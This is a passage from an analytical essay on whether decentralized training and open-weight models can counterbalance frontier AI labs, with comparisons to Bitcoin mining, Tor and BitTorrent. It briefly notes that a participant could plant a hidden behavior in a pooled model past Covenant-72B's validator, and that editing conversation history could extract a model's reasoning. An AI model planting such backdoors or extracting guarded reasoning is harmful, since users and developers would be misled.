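INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Machines can produce attempts separately and without the very latest weights. In INTELLECT-2, producing attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which the finished model did worse than the one it started from, though they couldn't tell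 whether decentralization was the cause.

Prime Intellect then trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in an ordinary cluster. Since the company's original purpose was decentralized training, this choice suggests that centralized training works better today. Epoch AI is more optimistic and thinks INTELLECT-3's success makes larger decentralized runs of the same kind more feasible.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to whether training over the internet can rival the frontier labs. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls Macrocosmos's run the largest of its kind over the open internet, but the model was trained on about a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant-72B. At the speed Cruz reports, including pauses to synchronize, the same 48 chips would have needed over four years to reach a trillion tokens. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on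 four machines. These experiments show that software can split a very large model across the internet, but neither produced a finished model that anyone could compare with a lab's.

Covenant-72B was trained on Subnet 3, part of the Bittensor network. Its developers left Bittensor soon afterwards, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes how those who carried on plan to train a trillion-parameter model. At Covenant-72B's average speed, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take over 50 years if the model used all its parameters for each token, or a little under two years if it used only 32 billion, as some large models do. So the plan depends on recruiting many more participants. The subnet has meanwhile released a much smaller model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which came out of an open competition to improve it.

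### How long catching up would take

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had been growing by a factor of about 20 a year and frontier runs by a factor of 5. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year, and the time to close it would be:

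t = ln(gap) / ln(growth of pooled runs / growth of frontier runs)

With a gap of 1,000, this gives ln(1,000) / ln(4), or about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. The result is much more sensitive to the growth rates than to the gap. If pooled runs grew by a factor of 10 a year instead of 20, they would take ten years to catch up, and at a factor of 5 they never would. If the labs ran short of money or electricity and their growth fell to a factor of 3 a year, catching up would take under four years.

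The 2026 runs in the table are well behind the trend. If pooled runs had kept growing twentyfold a year after Consilience, one would have used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that. If frontier runs grew fivefold in the meantime, they now use something like 5,000 times as much compute as pooled runs, and closing that gap would take about six years even if pooled runs returned to twentyfold annual growth. One slow year could be bad luck, but multiplying compute also gets harder as projects get bigger. The fast growth started from almost nothing in 2020, when a project could multiply its compute by persuading a few more people to join.

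Epoch AI also estimated how large a training run over the internet could be. A network with the peak computing speed of Folding@home, the protein-folding project, could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training run for GPT-4. The world's Bitcoin hardware cost about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That would have been enough for a frontier run in 2025, but if frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would exceed it in about a year.

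Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they do today, and could keep growing fast for three to six years. The estimate of three to six years looks too generous, because at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would be used up in less than three years, well before the two lines met. Epoch AI's overall judgment that decentralized developers probably won't reach the frontier this decade seems right.

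### Whether payment could bring in enough chips

Long would reply that these projects never paid people properly. He claims that contributors who earn a share of the model would supply more compute than any central cluster, as Bitcoin's miners did with electricity.

The world has enough chips for training over the internet to rival the frontier labs. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five largest owners had 71% of them. That leaves roughly 4.6 million for everyone else, over two and a half times what OpenAI was using. But most of these chips are already in use. Their owners would have to earn more from a share in an unfinished model, which might turn out to be worthless, than from renting the chips to someone who pays now. A Bitcoin miner faces less of this risk because the network pays continually in bitcoin, which the miner can sell the same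 day.

**Memory.** DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights and the figures used to adjust them, so a model of 72 billion parameters needs about 1.2 terabytes. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes. This is why each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide at least eight B200s, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent, or $36,000 a month. Anyone could join, but very few people could afford to. A startup can't easily economize on memory either, which Kryś and colleagues note often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

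The alternative, used by Pluralis and Macrocosmos, is to split the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis divided its model into seven stages. Without compression, the results passed between two stages would have come to 671 megabits for each small batch and taken over three seconds to send on the slowest connection allowed. Pluralis designed the model so that these results always fit in a hundredth of the space. People could then take part with a single gaming graphics card, and the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

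That is a real achievement, but the quality comparison is less complete than it looks. The data-center run that Avraham and colleagues used as a reference used the same compression, so comparing the two runs can show damage from machines dropping out but not from compression. They tested the compression separately on a model of about a billion parameters and found no harm. The reference run also covered less than half of the training.

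Toth and Oprisa are trying a more radical method, in which each machine trains its own block of the model toward the final answer without waiting for the others. In a small test on Wikipedia text, the method got a loss of 1.36, against about 1.32 for ordinary training (lower is better). In simulations, quality held up when 86% of the updates arrived on time and fell sharply below about 60%. It is too early to know whether this would work for a large model.

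**Bandwidth.** Splitting a model across machines means sending data constantly instead of every half hour, but this becomes easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passing between them but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Macrocosmos trained at about 65% of data-center speed, or about 53% after counting the pauses to synchronize. Epoch AI expects that bandwidth won't limit decentralized training soon, and later results support that. But a network that gets half as much out of each chip needs twice as many chips, or cheaper ones.

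Strangers who are paid for computation have a reason to fake it. One participant can also easily sabotage a plain average by sending a change so large that it swamps all the others. When Macrocosmos opened its first network to the public in June 2025, the network "fell over almost immediately," as Cruz admits, partly because of attacks. Orion-100B used only machines the company had rented itself.

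Covenant-72B had a better defense. A program called a validator tested participants' changes by applying them to the model and checking whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also checked whether predictions improved more on the text assigned to a participant than on other text, which helped catch people who copied someone else's work. The validator also scaled down unusually large changes. On average, 24 participants submitted work in each round and the validator accepted work from about 17, partly because the developers wanted to keep some participants in reserve.

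This works against laziness and crude sabotage, but it offers less protection against a careful attacker, who could submit changes that improve the model's predictions on ordinary text and also plant a hidden behavior. The validator is also a control point, because it decides whose work counts. The participants also exchanged their changes through storage at Cloudflare, an American company that could have refused to serve them.

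Pluralis kept even more control. A single server admitted machines to the network, and the company could remove any machine by declining to renew its credentials. The first and last stages ran entirely on Pluralis's own machines, which supplied about 30% of the computing power, and the company had four machines in each of the other stages. Pluralis therefore had a copy of every stage and could have put the full model together, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. It could also have stopped the run by turning off its machines.

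The run had plenty of willing contributors for its size. The network accepted about 60 machines at a time, and people at 612 internet addresses tried to join, about a third of them successfully. This gives Long some evidence that people want to take part. But all the chips in the run, including the company's, had a combined peak speed of only about 40 H100s. The network couldn't simply admit more machines, because extra copies of a stage drift apart and slow the learning. Governments could also make contributors nervous, which would matter much more if the network needed millions of them.

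Better methods alone won't close the gap with the frontier labs, because large companies can use them too, and one of them developed DiLoCo. Epoch AI doubts that frontier labs will train over the public internet, since they can afford efficient data centers. Long's network would have to grow faster than the labs for years, and so far its advantage is only a prediction about how people would respond to being paid.

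### Pooling by institutions

Universities, national laboratories and companies could pool whole clusters instead of gaming cards, which is the idea behind Project Tapestry. This avoids several of the problems above. The members know one another and can sign contracts, so they don't need to treat every update as a possible attack. Each can hold a full copy of a large model, and with so few members, DiLoCo loses little.

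Suppose eight institutions each contributed 5,000 H100s for 100 days. Together they would do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, though the loss from spreading the work over eight sites would reduce the effective total to about 9 × 10^25. That is almost 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B and perhaps a seventh of that used for the largest runs of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $190 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a group of governments. The run wouldn't match a frontier lab in 2026, but the gap would be much smaller than the one a network of volunteers faces.

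Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is using one modest cluster to train a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are used for each token. The run takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Each system has 72 chips, so the cluster has fewer than 800, yet it will do over five times as much computing as the whole Covenant-72B run. Marin publishes its code, data and results as it goes, so outsiders can check nearly everything. But the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the compute, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced, so researchers who want to repeat the run will need another donor.

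A coalition of institutions would depend less on any one benefactor, but it would be much easier to find than a crowd of anonymous contributors. A government could order the members on its territory to stop. If the members were spread over several countries, those elsewhere could continue more slowly with their own copies of the model. This falls well short of compute that nobody controls, but no single government or company could end the project alone.

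## Whether open weights already provide the counterweight

Anyone can already download AI models that are only a few months behind the best. If that is enough to keep a few labs from controlling AI, nobody needs a decentralized network to train more of them. Whether it is enough depends on what the counterweight is for, and people who use the word can mean any of three things:

1. **Access that nobody can withdraw.** People can go on using capable AI after a company or government has told them to stop.
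2. **Competition on price and terms.** Customers can leave a lab that overcharges or mistreats them, so the lab has a reason not to.
3. **An independent ability to produce the next model.** Someone outside the leading companies can train a new model when the current ones are out of date.

Published weights give people lasting access. They also create competition, but only while companies keep publishing new ones. They help least with producing the next model, which ultimately requires independent training.

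### How far behind the best open models are

Raschka measures the gap between open and closed models in days, using a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. Moonshot, a Chinese startup, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

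In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI does something similar with two composite scores of its own, one for general ability and one for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) directly compares scores, as well as how long a task each kind of model can handle. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, runs its own evaluations. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from benchmarks whose questions developers can't see.

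| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Composite score, December 2026 | 93 days; 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model |
| Epoch AI | General composite score, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | Cybersecurity score, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Composite score, September 2026 | 3 points |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
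| CAISI | Its own tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in cybersecurity |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private ones, 4–6 on public ones |

The private benchmarks are probably the fairest guide to general ability, because developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, and a model that does well on them may do worse on unfamiliar work. The gap also depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came first in a ranking for building websites but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. A gap of that size means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

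All these figures understate how far the public is behind the labs, because they count only released models, and the labs have stronger unreleased ones. If Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.1 for three months before its customers did, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about six months behind what the staff could use.

The gap has also narrowed and then widened again. According to Business Standard (2026), reporting on an earlier edition of Mozilla's study, closed models led by 8 points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. By July 2026 they led by 3.3 points.

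### Access for people who can run the model

Even a government would struggle to recall published weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party want American companies to depend less on Chinese models. They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove. Their chairmen think models would be much harder to trace, because people can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. That difficulty is an advantage for anyone afraid of losing access to a model.

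But the file is useless without chips, and the best open models need a lot of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes. Holding them would take 19 H100s or 63 good gaming cards, not counting the memory needed for users' text. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has enough memory. In late November a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), so the server would cost about $42,000 a month.

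Small users can avoid that bill by sharing hardware. To produce a token, chips have to read the parameters it needs from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A server that handles many people's requests together can share much of that reading among them, so a busy hosting company can serve each person far more cheaply than an office with its own machine. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens, so $42,000 buys 4.2 billion tokens. A company that needs fewer than that each month would usually save money by renting from a host, but its work would then still run in someone else's data center.

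A user of a hosted open-weight model is still in a better position than a customer of a closed lab, because the user can take the same model to another host, perhaps in another country. A government that wanted to cut off ordinary users would have to pressure every host those users can reach.

People who want to depend on nobody can run a smaller model. Mozilla found that in September the best model that fit on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fit on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year earlier or less. So the AI that is hardest to take away from people is about a year behind, and it may not be enough to defend a company against attackers using the newest models.

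### Competition that needs new releases

Open models are cheap. In September, the best one cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, according to Mozilla. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though no less than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 has fallen roughly 60-fold in 45 months, but part of that fall came from better chips and algorithms rather than from open weights.

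Mozilla also estimated in July that open models carry about a third of AI usage but earn only 4% of the revenue, so a unit of usage brings in about a twelfth as much money for open models as for closed ones. Competition has probably driven prices down to almost nothing where open models are good enough, and people probably also use open models mostly for work that nobody would pay much for. The labs can't charge much for tasks that an open model does equally well, but they still have little competition for the most valuable tasks.

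The terms for using open weights are also getting less generous. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. A price rise matters less when other hosts can offer the same weights, but new licenses limit their ability to do so. Amazon published Ergo in December under a license that requires some users to share revenue and sets rules on acceptable use (Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, *Podcast #21*, 2026). The House committees report that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Licenses can't physically stop people from running weights they have downloaded, but a hosting company that violates one may be sued.

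If companies stopped publishing open weights, the models already released would keep prices low for the tasks they can do. The labs would gradually face less competition as customers moved on to harder tasks.

### What the weights leave out

Zhang (2026) writes in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer* that it is easy to consume an AI model "but almost impossible to make one." Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Someone with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can run and change the model, but can't repeat the training that produced it, even with enough chips.

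Open weights do provide a head start. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says it performs like models roughly three or four times as large. An outside group could also start from published weights, and further training suits scattered machines better than training from scratch does. A decentralized network could therefore make progress without repeating the initial training, which is the most expensive step. But each improvement would start from a model that somebody else chose to publish, and if nobody published a newer one, the network would eventually have to train its own.

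A few organizations already train models independently and publish the weights, data and code. In Switzerland, a public consortium did this with a national model trained on public supercomputers. Decentralists want this kind of independence, but the consortium works on a far smaller scale than a frontier lab.

### Who publishes the models, and on whose chips

In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. Seven of the eight came from China. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so its figures leave out most people who use a chatbot directly, but they show that developers who choose an open model usually choose a Chinese one.

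Those companies can stop publishing whenever they like, or their government can make them stop. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and survive with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The committees have a political interest in emphasizing the danger, but a business that loses money by giving away its product does depend on whoever covers the loss.

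Chinese developers also depend on American chips, often rented in data centers abroad. The Commerce Department's rule on such rentals took effect on November 19. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Raschka's lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open model. If each Moonshot model arrived 64 days behind the frontier and nobody else released a better open model in between, the lag would reach about eight months before each new release at the present pace, and fourteen months if the interval doubled. American officials can therefore slow the supply of open models to the whole world, including their own citizens, without restricting copies already downloaded.

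American companies may fill some of the interval. Lambert found Ergo surprising because Amazon had closed its advanced AI lab in July, but Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a startup that published its first open model in October. Amazon and Nvidia have a lasting reason to support free models, because people need chips to run them. Their models are therefore a useful check on OpenAI and Anthropic, but do little to limit the power of the companies that own the compute.

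### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

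*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the defenses Anthropic described in October. The company stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which could get the model to reveal its reasoning. It also trained a system to detect bulk collection, banned tens of thousands of accounts and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning people could extract by 90 to 99%. An unnamed person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that such defenses were part of the reason the company's next flagship, GLM-5.5, had missed its planned November release.

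Distillation matters to the counterweight because a model that learned largely from Claude depends on Anthropic as well as on its own developer. Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers gained from it. One American official called it the main reason they had caught up so far, while people familiar with the companies told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long at the time of the estimate, so open models would overtake them in about 11 months if both trends continued. But distillation helps a developer catch up with a stronger model much more than it helps to pass one, so open models' faster growth may not last once they catch up.

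Researchers could have learned from the new defenses how much distillation mattered, if the lag had grown after October while everything else stayed the same. But the chip rule arrived about five weeks later and should also widen the lag. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare Chinese developers that lost a lot of overseas compute with those that lost little.

### The American debate over restricting open weights

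On July 24, 2026, 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, signed a letter warning Washington against restricting open models too heavily. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* compared open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported the letter in his first post on X, according to Tech Policy Press. Several of its supporters had a commercial interest in its position, since Nvidia sells the chips used to run these models and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that use them. Mozilla, which has little else in common with most of the other supporters, also signed.

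On August 4 the White House showed AI companies its framework for voluntary testing before release, which covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that officials might still ask to review open models if they became much more capable. Separately, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese models in late August.

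Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not banned Chinese open models from the commercial market or blacklisted their developers over distillation. Congress was considering narrower limits. One House bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would make the Pentagon stop using models from ten named companies and any model substantially derived from theirs. If these become law, an American startup that builds on Kimi may have to choose between Kimi and government customers. In November the House committees recommended building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are already in use, and punishing illicit distillation.

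The government mostly left published weights alone and restricted the chips used to train new ones, while the labs restricted their models' answers. This makes sense for the government, because a ban on published weights would mainly stop law-abiding businesses, and pirates would keep their copies. As a result, the freedom to download models has so far been more secure than the supply of new ones.

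### Whether an alternative has to match the frontier

Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center argue in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026) that open weights don't already provide a counterweight to concentrated AI. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chipmaking and frontier training remain concentrated but working alternatives exist for everything else. They also think most of these alternatives have little to do with the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

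Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In another of its examples, farmers in East Africa diagnose sick cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither needs the best model available. Eugene Cheah, who runs a company that hosts open models, makes a similar argument about businesses in TechRadar's *Why open source AI is worth fighting for*, comparing the best models to a Porsche that most companies don't need for every trip.

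Vance-Law and Bligen's map is good evidence that alternatives exist, but we can't tell from it how much power they take away from the labs. For example, diagnosing cassava disease on a phone helps farmers but doesn't restrain OpenAI.

The opposing view is that power goes to whoever has the best model. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to spread in repetitive automation, while closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A lab with more users would then improve faster and attract still more of them. The argument is stronger for contests where being second best can mean losing, such as attacking or defending a network. It is strongest if the best model also speeds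 up the development of its successor.

Market evidence could partly decide between these views. If customers switch quickly when an open model catches up on a particular task, and closed labs have to cut their prices and lose profits, then second-best models do limit the labs' power. If the labs move on to more valuable tasks and earn more, the limit is weak. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June offers another test. Researchers could ask its customers whether they moved to an open model, another closed one or none, and how much work they failed to finish.

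Contests between attackers and defenders need a more direct experiment. A security institute could give attackers the best closed model and defenders an open one, then vary the age of the open model to find how far behind it can be before defenders start to lose. If a four-month lag makes no difference, today's open weights are a real counterweight in cybersecurity. If it does, defenders would need a model much closer to the frontier, which neither open weights nor decentralized training now offers.

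Researchers should also track the gap in ability, since it can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. With task length doubling every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

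## What Bitcoin mining, Tor and BitTorrent show about surviving state pressure

If companies stopped publishing open weights, people who wanted new models outside the labs' control would have to train them together, perhaps against a government's wishes. No state has yet tried hard to shut down a decentralized AI network, so the closest evidence comes from older networks. Governments and courts have attacked Bitcoin mining, the anonymity network Tor and the file-sharing system BitTorrent for years. All three still work, but they had advantages that AI training lacks.

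### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Thousands of computers keep copies of Bitcoin's record of payments. About every ten minutes, one miner adds a batch of payments, called a block, and earns newly created bitcoin. Miners compete to add each block by having their machines try numbers until one number, combined with the block's contents, gives a result below a target. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares this to a lottery in which processing power generates the tickets. Winning takes a huge number of guesses, but any computer can check the winning number almost instantly. The network's total guessing speed is called its hashrate, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses a second.

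Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the software makes the lottery harder or easier so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart. If half the machines disappeared overnight, blocks would take about 20 minutes each for up to four weeks, then return to the normal pace. Bitcoin can therefore run on almost any amount of computing power, though more makes it harder to attack.

China had 75.5% of the world's hashrate in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Its share was already falling when the government ordered miners to stop in spring 2021. Total hashrate dropped 38% in June. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) puts the low point at 57 EH/s on June 27, although single-day estimates depend partly on luck. Hashrate recovered to 194 EH/s by late December, close to its level before the ban, and set a record of 248 EH/s in February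 2022.

Bitcoin mining recovered because miners could move their machines. A mining machine works by itself and needs little besides electricity and a slow internet connection. Owners shipped theirs abroad in containers, mostly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021).

| Share of world hashrate | China | United States | Kazakhstan | Russia |
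|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban (April–May 2021) | 44% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| August 2021 | 0% reported | 35% | 18% | 11% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% | 5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% | 37% | 2% | 17% |

The 2026 figures are from Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, published by the mining company Luxor. The earlier ones are Cambridge's, based on what mining pools reported. All are rough, because miners can disguise their locations. In Cambridge's 2024 survey of mining companies, 75% of the reported activity was in the United States. That is about twice Luxor's estimate of the US share, probably because American companies were more willing to answer.

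The reported zero for China was almost certainly wrong. In September 2021 its reported share jumped to 22%, and Cambridge doubted that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, many miners had never stopped and spent the summer routing their connections through other countries. Others worked from small, scattered sites, some with their own electricity supply.

By 2026 miners in China were producing about 115 EH/s, up from 71 EH/s in the month before the crackdown. Their power use may well have fallen, because newer machines do more with the same electricity. But if they were as efficient as the companies in Cambridge's survey, which used 7.3 gigawatts for 268 EH/s, they would draw about 3.1 gigawatts, over one and a half times the capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Mining is banned in China, and Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is still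 driving some of it out.

The refuges were less secure than they first seemed. Within months of the migration, Kazakhstan had power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown. It then raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. A government can also ban its citizens from a decentralized network and still use the network itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet the country's hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter, apparently because the state runs most of the machines.

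### Mining pools as a control point

At the current hashrate, the owner of one modern machine would win a block about once every 75 years. Miners therefore join pools, whose servers hand out work and divide the rewards. In most pools, the operator also chooses which payments go into the blocks. In a 2026 snapshot from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, Foundry had 26.6% of the hashrate, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%, about 74% in total.

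The real concentration is probably higher. b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) found that several smaller pools seem to pass on AntPool's work under their own names. With those pools counted as part of AntPool, six operators mined more than 95% of blocks, compared with less than 65% for the six largest in May 2017.

If the four largest pools refused to process someone's payment, the sender would have to wait for another pool to win a block, which would take about 38 minutes on average instead of ten. But pools with more than half the hashrate could also ignore every block that contained the payment, which would keep it out of the blockchain permanently.

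Miners can discourage censorship by switching pools almost instantly, and Cambridge notes that they have done so. This is a better safeguard than most cloud customers have, but it works only if miners notice the censorship and care about it, and most of them mine for profit.

### Tor and its unlisted entrances

Tor sends a user's traffic through three computers called relays, most of them run by volunteers. It encrypts the traffic in layers so that the user's address is visible only to the first relay and the website they are visiting only to the last.

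Tor publishes a list of its relays because users' software needs it, so a censor can download the list and block every address on it. China has done this for well over a decade. Russia began on December 1, 2021, according to OONI's *Russia started blocking Tor*. Tor Metrics, the project's statistics service, records that Russia also blocked the servers that distribute the list. Blocking Tor's website had less effect because, as Fortune (2021) reported, people who already had the software could keep using it and an American digital rights group hosted a copy of the site.

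Tor responds by running bridges, which are entry relays that it leaves off the public list. Some also make a connection look like ordinary web browsing. Telling users about a bridge without telling the censor is hard, because the censor can pose as a user. The censor can also test a suspicious address, as China does, by connecting to it and seeing whether it behaves like Tor.

In late 2024 Tor introduced a new type of bridge, a relay that helps people reach Tor where it is blocked. These bridges became vital for Russians, but by mid-2025 the authorities had found and blocked most of them, according to CyberInsider. Tor then changed how it handed them out, mainly by using the messaging app Telegram, so its workaround depended on a company that the Russian government could also block. In January 2026 requests for help from Russia rose, which the Tor Project attributed to news that Russia might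 block Telegram.

Tor has lost some of its Russian users, but far from all. When the blocking began, the project estimated that Tor had more than 300,000 daily users in Russia. In the forum thread *Apparently, a new wave of Tor blocking is underway in Russia*, a user later read Tor's statistics as showing about 240,000, including people who use bridges. That is roughly a fifth fewer, but the blocking may have kept out many more people than that, because the war in Ukraine and wider censorship gave people new reasons to use Tor. Tor's users are also a tiny share of the 136 million people that OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* counts as online in Russia.

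There is still demand in China too. Tor Project's *User Support report for December 2025* lists 186 requests from Chinese speakers for help getting around censorship, and the number rose to 315 in January. Russian-speaking countries accounted for 114 requests in December and 156 in January. These counts include only people who knew whom to ask and had a way to do it, so we can infer little from them about how many others gave up.

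Censorship on this scale is expensive. Russian censors would have 60 billion rubles, about $780 million, between 2025 and 2027 to improve their blocking of VPNs, commercial services that also hide a user's traffic, according to an industry representative quoted in TechRadar's *Russia’s battle against VPNs is entering a new phase*. The government may think the money well spent even if some people always get through. OSW, a Warsaw think tank, considers a complete information blackout unlikely but expects more self-censorship and a much smaller audience for independent media.

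Tor also has an identifiable coordinator. A nonprofit in the United States develops the software, and a handful of trusted servers determine which relays are on the network's list. Russia and China can block these servers but can't order their operators to stop, so Tor's survival depends partly on other governments leaving the project alone.

### BitTorrent, lawsuits and streaming

BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, lets people share files without a central server. The publisher's software cuts a file into pieces and computes a short fingerprint of each. Each user downloads pieces from other users, checks them against the fingerprints and passes them on while still collecting the rest. The file stays available as long as the people sharing it have every piece between them.

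Napster, an earlier music service, kept a central index of its users' songs, and US courts forced it to close in 2001. BitTorrent had no central index to shut down, so copyright owners pursued the users, the websites that listed files and the internet providers that carried the traffic. Users were easy to find because people sharing a file can see one another's internet addresses. The American record industry sued about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, though most of them used older networks such as Kazaa.

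The websites were harder to eliminate. Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay, the best-known index of files, in 2006, but it was back within three days. A court sentenced four people connected with it to prison in 2009. A second raid in 2014 took it offline for about seven weeks. KickassTorrents, a larger site by then, closed in 2016 after Polish police arrested its alleged owner at the request of the United States.

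Adermon and Liang found that after a Swedish law made it easier to identify file sharers in April 2009, internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose. Both effects had mostly vanished after six months, probably because few people got caught. In Britain, Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang found that blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 mostly sent people to other pirate sites. But blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 reduced piracy and led the people affected to use legal subscription services about 10% more. Blocking many sites at once worked better because finding a substitute took more effort.

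Legal streaming probably drew more people away from BitTorrent than lawsuits did. Spotify and Netflix offered most of what casual users wanted, free or for a small monthly fee, with no risk of being sued. The analysis company CacheLogic estimated that BitTorrent carried about a third of internet traffic in 2004. By 2018 Sandvine, which makes network equipment, put all file sharing at 3% of download traffic and 22% of upload traffic. But total traffic grew roughly a hundredfold between those years, so people may have been sharing more data over BitTorrent than ever, even as its share of traffic fell.

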